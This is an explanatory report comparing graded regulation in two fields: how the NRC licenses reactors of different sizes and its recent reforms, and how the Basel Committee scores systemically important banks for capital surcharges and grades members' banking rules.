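Today most research reactors produce less than 10 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a typical power reactor, so classifying reactors by purpose usually separates them by hazard too. The NRC also classifies research reactors by power. A research reactor above 10 megawatts, or above 1 megawatt for certain designs, counts as a testing facility and needs the committee review and the hearing as well.

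### Fuel plants

Factories that make reactor fuel belong to neither class. The NRC licenses them to possess nuclear material and sets their duties according to the material's type, enrichment and quantity, much as in Categories I to III.

The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the annual fee at $5.827 million for a plant that handles highly enriched uranium and $1.975 million for one that makes low-enriched fuel. The NRC calculates these fees from scores for the general regulatory effort each type of plant requires. Per plant, the scores for highly enriched uranium are nearly twice as high for safety and 6.5 times as high for safeguards. Most of the difference in fees therefore comes from safeguards, which suggests that the extra work lies more in guarding and accounting for the material than in preventing accidents.

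### A power reactor and a research reactor

The two older routes to a reactor licence are named after parts of the federal regulations. Under Part 50, the applicant first gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. Part 52 allows a combined licence for construction and operation.

Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 for combined licences for two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, each producing about 3,400 megawatts of heat. For its safety analysis, the company had to assume serious accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and calculate the fuel temperature, the pressure in the containment building and the radiation dose at the edge of the site. The calculated dose could not exceed 25 rem in the worst two hours, about 80 times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

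NRC staff and the expert committee reviewed the analysis. The five commissioners then questioned the company and the staff at a public hearing, which the law required even if nobody objected to the plant. Opponents could also ask for a separate, contested hearing on specific issues. In February 2012 the commissioners approved the licences by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to safety changes prompted by the Fukushima accident.

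The company still could not load fuel until it had completed hundreds of inspections and tests to show that the finished plant matched the approved design. The NRC accepted the results for the first reactor in August 2022. That reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, more than 15 years after the application.

Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in August 2022 to build a 1-megawatt research reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt. Applicants for research reactors can usually base the safety analysis on one hypothetical accident worse than any they consider credible. The law required a hearing only if someone asked for one. The NRC issued the construction permit in September 2024, but the university needed a second licence to operate the reactor.

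The university's review took about half as long as Vogtle's, for a reactor with a few ten-thousandths of the power, and it covered only construction. Review time clearly does not shrink in proportion to the hazard, perhaps partly because the technology was new to the reviewers. The gap is much wider in the duties that continue after licensing:

| Duty | Large power reactor | Small research reactor |
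|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | Evacuation or shelter within about 10 miles, control of food and water within about 50 | Often only the reactor site itself |
| Security | Armed guards able to resist trained attackers, tested in mock assaults | Locks, alarms and help from police, depending on the material held |
| Inspection | Resident inspectors at the plant, plus visiting specialists | A visit every year or two |
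| Annual NRC fee, 2026 | $5.879 million, including fuel storage | $98,200, but most operators are exempt |

Resident inspectors are NRC employees with offices at the plant. They can walk into the control room at any hour without notice. The NRC moves them to another site after some years so they do not grow too close to the staff they inspect.

The NRC also charges applicants $337 an hour for the review, or $154 an hour if they are developing advanced reactors. A hypothetical 50,000-hour review would cost $16.9 million at the full rate and $7.7 million at the reduced one. Even the larger sum is tiny compared with the more than $30 billion that the two Vogtle reactors cost, but it could be a serious expense for a start-up. Applicants also have to pay for their own engineers and tests.

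### Rules written for another kind of reactor

Part 50 dates from 1956. According to NRC (2026), the agency built it around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the chain reaction. Many of its requirements are written for particular equipment or a particular way of failing. The rules on emergency cooling, for example, limit the temperature of the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, because hot zirconium reacts with steam and releases hydrogen. The Abilene reactor has no such tubes and does not use water to cool its fuel. Designers of such reactors had to request exemptions from rules that made no sense for them, then negotiate what to do instead.

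This year's fee for a large reactor comes to about $5,900 per megawatt of electricity for a 1,000-megawatt plant, but the same fee would be nearly $118,000 per megawatt for a 50-megawatt plant. The NRC introduced a sliding fee for small light-water reactors in 2016 and extended it to other designs in 2023. Nobody pays it yet, because no small modular reactor is operating in the United States. In 2023 the NRC also let developers of small reactors argue for an emergency zone of less than ten miles.

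A 2019 law required the NRC to write, by the end of 2027, rules that would suit any technology. Those rules, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. They set safety goals and give applicants more choice in how to meet them. An applicant works out which events could release radiation, how likely and how severe they are, and which design features will keep doses within the limits. It must then support those claims with some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience.

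The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, points out that this freedom requires applicants to build robust risk models to show that they meet the goals. Under a prescriptive rule, a small company at least knows what to build, even if the rule may be a bad fit. Part 53 is optional, so the designer of a conventional reactor can stay with Part 50 or 52. It is too early to know whether Part 53 saves time. Nobody could apply before the end of April, and even an 18-month review begun that day would run until October 2027.

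### The reforms ordered in May 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on May 23, 2025 that goes much further than Part 53. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, in the Federal Register (2025), calls for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. The NRC would have to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The order also requires the agency to cut staff, though not necessarily in reactor licensing, and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

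The NRC was supposed to finish the new rules by late November 2026, but its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

The NRC has completed some parts of the order. In June it capped the fees it can charge for many reviews, but left the binding deadlines to a later rule. In October it finalized a rule that Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The rule lets applicants use safety evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already tested. A week later the NRC introduced faster procedures for contested hearings, which should settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America.

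The largest changes were still proposals at last report. They include a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks it may be the most consequential in a generation. The NRC has also proposed new rules on security, radiation protection and environmental review, and a separate licensing route for microreactors, which are very small reactors that factories could mass-produce.

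### Did licensing stop construction?

The order blames the NRC for the collapse in reactor building. It says that companies completed 133 civilian reactors that the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978. It says that the NRC has authorized only a fraction of that number since 1978, and that only two of those have entered commercial operation. It also says that hourly billing rewards the agency for slow reviews.

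The figures do not show that licensing was the cause. Orders for reactors had already fallen sharply in the 1970s, as electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. The order's wording also implies that companies failed to finish reactors the NRC had approved. In South Carolina, for example, the owners of two reactors licensed in 2012 abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. At Vogtle, construction took more than eleven years, compared with four for the licence.

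The complaint about hourly billing is even weaker. By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from certain excluded activities. It expected to collect $188.2 million this year in charges for specific services and sets annual fees to cover the remaining $630.6 million. A slow review therefore costs the applicant more, but it mostly changes who pays and adds little to the agency's total income.

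Licensing may still have done harm that these comparisons miss. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, new requirements forced owners to redesign plants already under construction, at great expense. Licensing statistics also omit companies that decided not to apply after looking at the process. The case for reform is strongest for small and unfamiliar designs, because the old rules fitted them worst and the fixed costs were hardest for them to absorb.

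### Speed and independence

Critics worry more about who now controls the regulator than about any single rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must submit new regulations to the White House for approval. Nieh told Murphy that the NRC still made its own decisions and would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

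That assurance may be hard to keep. Under the order, the countdown to the deadline should pause only when the applicant is at fault. The NRC could still refuse an application it had not had time to resolve, but the order also says the deadline must let a reasonably diligent applicant succeed. Trump has also shown that he is willing to remove commissioners. He dismissed Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause.

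The NRC also has fewer staff. Its reactor safety programme budgeted for about 1,237 people in 2026, down from 1,333 the year before, mostly because of voluntary resignations. Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025) had already called the agency understaffed when Trump signed the orders.

The finished rules are more reassuring than the order. Trump wanted the NRC to look only at new risks when another department had already tested a design. The October rule still requires applicants to meet all NRC requirements and explain any difference in design, site or hazards. A November rule narrows the expert committee's reviews to novel designs and important safety questions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It could be a sensible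 use of scarce experts, but it depends on somebody recognizing which questions are novel before the committee has looked at them.

Some supporters of faster licensing are uneasy as well. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear power, wants more openness and protections for public health. In *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, it asks the NRC to publish the staff's recommendations and the commissioners' votes. Those records would help outsiders see whether the commissioners were overruling their own engineers. Accident statistics will not show whether the new rules are safe for a long time, because serious accidents are rare and nobody has yet operated a reactor licensed under them.

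### What the grading rests on

The NRC can decide in advance how much to require of a reactor because engineers can estimate much of its hazard before it starts operating. Fission creates radioactive atoms at a rate set by the reactor's power. Iodine-131, one of the most dangerous products in an accident, has a half-life of eight days, so during steady operation the amount levels off within about two months at a value proportional to the power. A 1-megawatt reactor can therefore hold at most about 1/3,400 as much iodine-131 as one of the new Vogtle reactors. The stock of longer-lived products also depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor, which the operator knows.

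Analysts then estimate how much radioactive material would escape from the fuel and the building, where the wind would carry it and what dose people would receive. These steps are less certain, and an analysis can omit the event that causes an accident. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami much higher than the plant could withstand disabled the cooling, and three reactors melted down.

A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains. For a very small reactor, that limit may be low enough to justify having no evacuation plan, even if the regulator distrusts the details of the accident analysis. For a large reactor, the limit is far too high to be reassuring, so the safety case has to show that a major release is very unlikely. This is hardest to show for a new design, which has little or no operating history.

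## Capital surcharges for systemically important banks

The Basel Committee scores large banks on accounting figures that should be related to the harm their failure would cause, and its standards require extra capital from the highest scorers. Nobody can measure that harm as directly as engineers can estimate a reactor's radioactive contents from its power, because much of the harm would come from the reactions of depositors, other banks and markets.

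### What capital is for

Capital is funding that a bank never has to repay, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits. Suppose a bank has made €100 billion of loans, using €92 billion from depositors and lenders and €8 billion of capital. If €5 billion of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else, but if €10 billion go bad, it can no longer repay them all in full. The bank lends out its capital along with its other funds, so a capital requirement restricts how the bank funds itself more than how it uses the money.

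Regulators set the capital requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. When the Basel Committee designed the surcharges, its standard for an ordinary bank was 7%, made up of a 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% buffer.

Without regulation, a large bank will probably hold too little capital. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) explains that a bank weighs its own gains and losses but not the costs its failure would impose on others. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, they also have less reason to monitor it, and it can borrow more cheaply than its rivals. Governments rescued banks on a massive scale in the crisis that began in 2007. Extra capital makes a bank less likely to need a rescue, but it does not make a failure less damaging.

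### From balance sheet to surcharge

The G-SIB score has five categories, each worth 20%.

| Category | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, which include some commitments that are not on the balance sheet |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Assets it looks after for clients, payments it handles, share and bond issues it underwrites, and its trading volume |
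| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, assets without an observable market price ("Level 3" assets), and securities held for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside its home country |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of banks and multiplies the result by 10,000. The sample, which stands in for the world banking system, contains the 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that supervisors add. At the end of 2024 the sample had total exposures of €112.3 trillion, so a bank with exposures of €3.4 trillion had a share of about 3% and a size score of about 300 points. The Committee combines the indicator scores within each category and then averages the five category scores.

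Suppose a bank has shares of 3% in size, 4% in interconnectedness, 5% in substitutability, 4% in complexity and 4% in cross-border activity. Its category scores are 300, 400, 500, 400 and 400, which average 400.

The Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives 130 points as the current lowest boundary and 100 points as the width of each bucket. The banks in the table come from the list of November 25, 2026, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

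| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

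The bank with 400 points has a surcharge of 2.0%. The surcharge would stay at that level until the bank reached 430 points, and would then rise to 2.5%. If the bank had risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion, the increase would require it to hold another €5 billion of capital.

A euro of Level 3 assets adds about fifty times as many points to a bank's score as a euro of total exposures. On the 2024 totals, a bank could gain 30 points by adding about €34 billion to its Level 3 assets or about €1.7 trillion to its total exposures, ignoring the effect on the totals and on other indicators. Level 3 assets carry only a third of the weight of total exposures, but each euro counts for more because the whole sample holds only €756 billion of them. These assets are hard to value and to sell in a crisis, but nobody has shown that they are fifty times as dangerous. The ratio follows from the Committee's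 decision to weight the categories equally. The Committee preferred a simple set of indicators to statistical models of systemic risk, which in 2013 it considered too immature.

The score is also relative, so a bank that grows as fast as the rest of the sample keeps the same score, even if the industry is growing faster than the economy. The sample's total exposures rose by 69% in euros between 2013 and 2024, but that growth alone could not move an average bank into a higher bucket.

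### The cap and the empty bucket

Substitutability measures how hard it would be for other firms to take over a bank's services. When the Committee tried its formula on three years of data, this category affected the results more than the Committee had intended. A few banks dominate payments, underwriting and custody (the safekeeping of other people's securities). The Committee therefore departed from the formula and capped the category at 500 points.

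A custodian that scores 1,200 in this category is treated as scoring 500, so the category adds 100 points to its overall score instead of 240. The cap stops one specialised business from moving a bank up several buckets. But once a bank reaches the cap, taking over more of the world's payments adds nothing to its score in this category, although its customers would have fewer alternatives if it failed. The bank in the earlier example is already at the cap and would have to gain its 30 points in other categories.

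The top bucket, bucket 5, is empty by design. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point with each bucket up to bucket 4, then by a full point in bucket 5. If a bank ever enters bucket 5, the Committee will add a sixth bucket at 4.5%, so that there is always a higher charge than the one the largest bank faces. JPMorgan is currently the only bank close enough to bucket 5 for this to matter much. For the 16 banks in bucket 1, the relevant boundaries are scores of 130 and 230.

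### How the Committee chose the numbers

When the Basel Committee first set the threshold in 2011, it looked at how the scores clustered and then applied supervisory judgement. A gap between two groups of scores is a convenient place for a boundary because fewer banks are close enough to dispute their position. But the gap only shows how banks differ from one another, not how much harm is too much. The Committee published fixed boundaries in November 2013, based on data from the end of 2012, and they have not changed since.

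Supervisors can still move an individual bank across a boundary, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence about the damage its failure would do. They may not argue that the bank is well run, or that its country is good at handling bank failures. Because the standard is a minimum, the Committee requires a stronger case from a home supervisor that wants to lower its bank's requirement than from one that wants to raise it. The reverse applies to foreign supervisors.

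To set the size of the surcharges, the Committee relied largely on the expected-impact approach, which tries to make this product equal for all banks:

Expected impact = probability of failure × damage if the bank fails

If a G-SIB's failure would do four times as much damage as an ordinary bank's, the G-SIB should be a quarter as likely to fail. The next step is to estimate how much extra capital would achieve that. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra percentage point of capital halves the probability of failure. The G-SIB would then need two extra points, and a bank whose failure would do eight times as much damage as an ordinary bank's would need three.

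The real relationship between capital and failure is much less certain. The Committee assumed that banks fail when their capital falls to 4.5%, that an ordinary bank holds 7%, and that the most important bank would do three to five times as much damage as an ordinary one. It calculated a top surcharge of just under 2% to just over 2.5% using past bank profits and losses, and 5 to 8% using a model based on share prices. Raising the damage ratio from three to five added about 0.8 percentage points.

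The Committee also compared the long-run costs and benefits of capital, which pointed to a surcharge of about 3.5%. Estimates based on how much less too-big-to-fail banks pay to borrow varied so widely that the Committee considered them useful only as a cross-check. It put the central range of all its results at 2 to 4% and chose 2.5%, towards the lower end, for the highest bucket that contained any banks.

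The calculation supports the general idea better than it supports the steps. The Committee suggests treating a bank just below the lowest boundary as the ordinary bank, and the score as a rough measure of the damage a bank's failure would do. The failure of a bank at 430 points would then do about 3.3 times the damage of one at 130, which fits the assumed range. But the failure of a bank at 130 points would do almost the same damage as one at 129, so the bank at 130 should need almost no extra capital, yet its surcharge is 1%. Regulators may have good practical reasons for a noticeable first step, but it does not come from the formula.

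### Why American surcharges are higher

The Basel surcharge is a minimum, and the United States goes further. Under a rule that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2015, a large American bank first calculates its score using method 1, which is roughly the Basel method. If the score is 130 or more, the bank is a G-SIB and must also calculate a method 2 score. It must then meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges.

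Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, which is mostly money borrowed for short periods from other financial firms and large investors. These lenders can refuse to renew their loans within days, and the bank may then have to sell assets at whatever price it can get. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) gives the current formula for this part of the score:

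Funding score = 350 × weighted short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank with $300 billion of such funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a funding score of 105 points. If it replaces risky loans with safe bonds and its risk-weighted assets fall to $800 billion, the score rises to 131, even though its assets are safer and it has borrowed no more. The Fed now wants to measure the funding as an absolute amount rather than relative to risk-weighted assets.

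The other four categories use fixed coefficients, based on world totals from 2012 and 2013, to make scores predictable. Under method 1, a bank's score can rise even when it cuts its activities, because foreign banks have cut theirs by more or because exchange rates have moved. With fixed coefficients, the score depends only on the bank's own figures.

The Basel Committee originally planned the same solution, holding the totals constant for three years at a time. It chose annual updates instead because it concluded that it could not properly remove the effect of exchange rates and that each three-yearly update could cause a sudden jump in scores.

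Method 2 uses fixed coefficients that take no account of inflation or economic growth, so its scores tend to rise over time. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined score of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18% under method 2 but fell by 3% under method 1. Part of the 18% rise therefore reflects a larger economy rather than more dangerous banks, and the Fed proposed a correction for this in March 2026.

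Even without this drift, American surcharges would be higher than the Basel ones. According to a Federal Reserve (2015) staff memo, the Fed deliberately calibrated method 2 to give higher results in most cases. The Fed used the same expected-impact reasoning as Basel, with a large non-G-SIB bank as the point of comparison. Its white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to set the surcharge, so two regulators can start from the same principle and reach quite different results.

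JPMorgan's US capital surcharge is double its 2.5% Basel surcharge, according to *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025). Six of the eight US global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) now face a higher surcharge at home than under Basel, and *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that the difference has never been larger.

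### What changed in November 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, publishes the list each November. The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before. Only two changed buckets, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Three banks moved in 2025. Bank of America and ICBC went up to bucket 3, and Deutsche Bank went down to bucket 1.

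The complexity category contributed most to changes in scores in both years. That is unsurprising if fairly small holdings of Level 3 assets can add as many points to a bank's score as trillions of euros of ordinary business.

A move to a higher bucket takes effect fourteen months after the list is published, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet its new surcharge of 2%. The delay gives a bank time to build capital from profits instead of hurriedly selling shares or cutting lending. A move to a lower bucket takes effect at once unless the national authority delays it, so MUFG could benefit immediately.

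Over a longer period, the ranking has shifted towards China. Mok (2026), in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*, reports that the combined score of Chinese banks passed that of American banks for the first time this year. American banks' scores for size and substitutability fell, but because scores are shares of a total, this does not mean that the banks shrank.

The ranking depends on figures that the banks supply and national authorities validate. Most are year-end figures, so banks can temporarily reduce them before the reporting date, a practice known as window dressing. An error in one bank's figures also affects other banks, because it changes the total used to calculate every bank's share.

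### The other duties of a G-SIB

A G-SIB that falls short of its surcharge keeps its licence, but it must agree a plan with its supervisor to rebuild its capital and faces limits on the dividends it can pay until it has done so. The bank can therefore draw on the extra capital in bad times.

FSB (2025) lists three further duties, which apply in every bucket:

- **Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC).** The bank must have enough capital and long-term debt to bear losses if it fails. Authorities can write off the debt or turn it into shares, so that investors pay for the failure before taxpayers do.
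- **Resolution planning.** The bank and its regulators prepare for an orderly failure, and senior officials from the countries involved review the plans.
- **Closer supervision.** Supervisors expect more of the bank's risk management, internal controls and ability to collect data on its own risks.

A bank that crosses 130 points takes on all of these as well as the 1% surcharge, so the regulatory burden jumps at the lowest boundary by more than the surcharge alone.

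The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest American banks, uses the expected-impact formula to argue that the surcharge and TLAC requirements overlap. If TLAC cuts the probability of failure to 0.7 of its former level and the damage to 0.9, the expected impact falls to 0.63. The Forum argues that the surcharge had already made a G-SIB's expected impact equal to an ordinary bank's, so the surcharge should now come down.

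The logic is sound if one accepts the formula and the two figures, but the figures are hard to test because G-SIBs rarely fail. The closest case is Credit Suisse, which was in bucket 1, had met its capital requirements and had a resolution plan when customers began to withdraw money on a huge scale. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, with public support, instead of carrying out the plan. If governments hesitate to use these plans in a crisis, regulators should be careful about assuming that the plans reduce the damage.

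Credit Suisse's place in the lowest bucket had given no warning, since the scores leave out the chance of failure.

### Forecast costs and later growth

Before the surcharges took effect, an international group of economists forecast how much they would slow economic growth. An earlier estimate had found that raising capital by one percentage point at all banks over eight years would slow growth by about 0.02 percentage points a year. G-SIBs provided roughly a third of lending in the countries studied, so the group calculated that the same increase for them alone would slow growth by about 0.007 points a year, or 0.011 points if they had only four years to adjust. The group expected growth to recover afterwards.

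It put the benefit of the whole G-SIB framework at 0.4 to 0.5% of GDP a year, because financial crises would be less common. On these figures the surcharges are well worth their cost, since even 2.5 extra points at every G-SIB would reduce GDP by only about 0.14% over eight years. The cost could be lower if other banks took over some of the lending, or higher if they also raised their loan rates. The benefit is much harder to check because it depends on how many crises the framework prevents.

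The indicator totals give some idea of how banking has changed since. They cover the whole sample, including banks that pay no surcharge.

| Indicator | End of 2013 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | €66.3 trillion | €112.3 trillion | +69% |
| Claims on other financial firms | €7.7 trillion | €11.3 trillion | +46% |
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | €640 trillion | €716 trillion | +12% |
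| Level 3 assets | €595 billion | €756 billion | +27% |

Banks' complex activities grew more slowly than their total business, which is the intended effect of a charge on complexity. But other post-crisis rules also made derivatives and trading more expensive, and the definitions of some indicators have changed. The timing also makes it harder to credit the surcharges, because Level 3 assets fell to €387 billion by the end of 2017, while the surcharges were still being phased in, and have almost doubled since.

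There is less evidence that the surcharges limited banks' growth. American G-SIBs, which face the highest surcharges, have grown faster since 2020 than they did before. The Fed links this to the pandemic, when government and central bank support greatly increased deposits by people and companies. A surcharge of a few percent may well have made these banks safer, but it did not stop them from growing as deposits rose.

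## How states grade each other's banking rules

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, but most members write its standards into their own rules. Basel III, the package of standards that followed the financial crisis, was due to take full effect in 2019. According to an older article in Investment Executive, 27 countries had final rules on capital and liquidity before then.

Since 2012, members have also graded one another's rules through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). Some governments have rewritten their rules to avoid a low grade, even though it carries no formal penalty.

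### How a review works

A review takes about a year under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The jurisdiction under review (a country or the EU) first compares its rules with the Basel text and sends this self-assessment to the Committee's permanent staff six to eight months before publication. The staff assemble a team of experts from other members' central banks and supervisors, usually led by a Committee member or someone of similar rank. The team leader and the jurisdiction agree on the standards to review, a timetable and a sample of banks. The sample should normally cover at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard.

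Two experts examine each part of the rules. The first reads it line by line and flags anything that does not clearly meet the Basel standard. The second removes the flags where the wording differs but the practical result is the same. The team then asks the authorities to explain the remaining deviations and supply data. It can also meet local banks without their regulators present.

Next, the team estimates how much each deviation changes the figures that the sample banks report. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and, under the Basel rules, €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 10%. If a national discount on certain loans cuts its risk-weighted assets to €96 billion, the bank reports 10.4% without raising any capital. The team also asks whether a deviation that is harmless today could realistically become important within three years. For some deviations,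 such as a missing rule on how banks govern their internal models, the team has to rely on judgement.

The cut-off date falls about three months before publication. The team considers any rule the jurisdiction has finalised by then, even if banks get up to six more months to apply it. The authorities see the preliminary grades only shortly before the cut-off, but they hear about most problems earlier and so have time to fix some. They can ask for a delay, which should not normally exceed three months.

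Three or four officials from outside the team then check whether the grades are proportionate to the deviations. The full Committee approves the report by consensus, and footnotes record any remaining disagreement. The member under review may comment but takes no part in the decision. The Committee publishes the report with that member's response. If the member later changes its rules, it must report the changes and can ask for a better grade.

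### From deviations to a grade

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or very unlikely to have any |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

The team grades each component of a standard and then the standard as a whole. In both cases it first adds up the deviations it can measure to get a preliminary grade. The other deviations can lower that grade but cannot raise it. The overall grade should be no more than one step above the grade of the worst component. For example, a jurisdiction with one non-compliant component should get no better than "partially non-compliant" overall. The Basel Committee calls this limit a "soft expectation", so a team can depart from it if it explains why.

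No numerical threshold separates "limited" from "significant" effects, so two teams could grade the same effect differently. The Committee relies on comparison with earlier reports to keep grades consistent.

Assessors also have to remove all the deviations at once when they work out the overall grade, because deviations that have no effect individually can matter together. For example, the final Basel III standards include an output floor, which stops a bank from using its own models to cut its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Suppose a bank's models give €80 billion and the national version of the formula gives €100 billion. The floor is €72.5 billion and has no effect. Now suppose the national formula contains two deviations, each of which lowers the result by €8 billion. Correcting either one raises the floor to €78.3 billion, which is still below €80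 billion. Correcting both raises it to €84.1 billion, and the bank needs more capital.

### What the grade leaves out

RCAP assessors compare a country's written rules with the Basel standard, whereas IAEA inspectors visit plants and take measurements. RCAP assessors do not check whether banks follow the rules or whether the supervisor enforces them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervision separately. A country could therefore get the top RCAP grade even if its regulator enforced the rules weakly. Switzerland's capital rules earned that grade in 2013, ten years before Credit Suisse collapsed. The collapse does not prove the grade wrong, because the assessors had not examined how Switzerland supervised the bank.

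Assessors also treat national rules that are stricter than Basel's as compliant, because the standards are minimums. But a strict rule in one area cannot offset a lax one in another. If a country's lax rule raises banks' reported capital ratios by 0.3 percentage points and its strict rule lowers them by 0.5, its requirements are tougher overall than Basel's, but assessors grade it on the 0.3-point increase. The grade therefore measures how closely a country follows the agreement, which is only loosely related to how safe its banks are.

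### A new name for the third grade

On October 2, 2025, the Basel Committee (2025) renamed the third grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer. A reader could easily take the old name to be worse than plain "non-compliant". Press releases now also state where each grade falls on the scale. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) quotes an early example, which describes Britain's grade as "one notch below the highest overall grade".

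The new name is milder as well as clearer. "Partially non-compliant" could almost describe the second grade, since jurisdictions with that grade also fail to comply in part. The Committee gave no sign of wanting to spare anyone embarrassment, but the next jurisdiction to get the third grade will probably face gentler headlines. The change suggests that central bankers think people pay attention to the wording.

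### China fixed its rules and the EU kept its exemptions

China's bank regulator issued four supplementary documents in July 2013, before its cut-off date and while assessors were examining its capital rules. They covered exposures to clearing houses, disclosure of capital, internal credit models and questions of interpretation. The Committee published its report that September and graded China's rules compliant overall. China had joined the Committee only in 2009, so a good first report may have mattered more to it than to an older member.

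Each RCAP report lists the corrections that the jurisdiction made during the review. The final grades don't reflect these changes, because they describe the rules after correction. Counting the corrections across all the reports would give only a rough measure of the reviews' success, because one correction may reword a definition while another adds billions to capital requirements.

In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant and the United States' largely compliant. Most components of the EU rules scored well, but the derivatives component got the lowest grade. Basel III requires capital against the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party has become more likely to default. The EU had exempted banks' contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments, partly so that businesses could hedge cheaply. Assessors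 also objected to the EU's treatment of credit risk, including a discount of about 24% on the capital required for loans to small businesses. Under today's one-step guidance, the derivatives grade alone would normally limit the EU to materially non-compliant overall.

European officials have long argued that such comparisons are unfair, because the EU applies Basel standards to all its banks while the United States applied them in full only to the largest. Assessors record a jurisdiction's reasons but do not factor them into the grade.

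The EU kept its position on the main points. In 2019 it extended the small-business discount and added another for infrastructure, and its 2024 banking law kept the derivatives exemption. It sent the Basel Committee progress reports every March from 2016 to 2019, but the Committee still lists the 2014 report as its latest assessment of the EU's risk-based capital rules. Japan, by contrast, had a follow-up assessment of its capital rules in 2016.

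The two cases probably differ more because of the deviations than because of the governments. China was filling gaps that few people had a reason to defend, while the EU's exemptions were deliberate, and companies and legislators wanted them.

### Reviews of G-SIB and leverage rules

In June 2016 the Committee published reviews of G-SIB rules in China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, and graded all five compliant. According to riskcompliance.biz, the reviews covered every member jurisdiction that was home to a G-SIB at the time.

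These reviews are now out of date. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists no G-SIB review for Canada, whose first bank joined the G-SIB list in 2017, and no separate one for Britain since it left the EU.

The Committee is again reviewing part of the G-SIB framework, in a new round on the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposures without weighting them for risk. A G-SIB must exceed the ordinary minimum by half its surcharge, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs an extra 1%. The Committee has published reports dated October 2026 on Australia, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Canada's report was due in the same quarter, and those on the EU, China, Indonesia and the United States should follow by mid-2027.

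Reviews of the final Basel III rules on risk-weighted assets are more demanding and will take much longer. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) begins with Hong Kong at the end of 2026, reaches the EU and the United States in the second quarter of 2029 and finishes a year later.

### Why members comply, and why they are late

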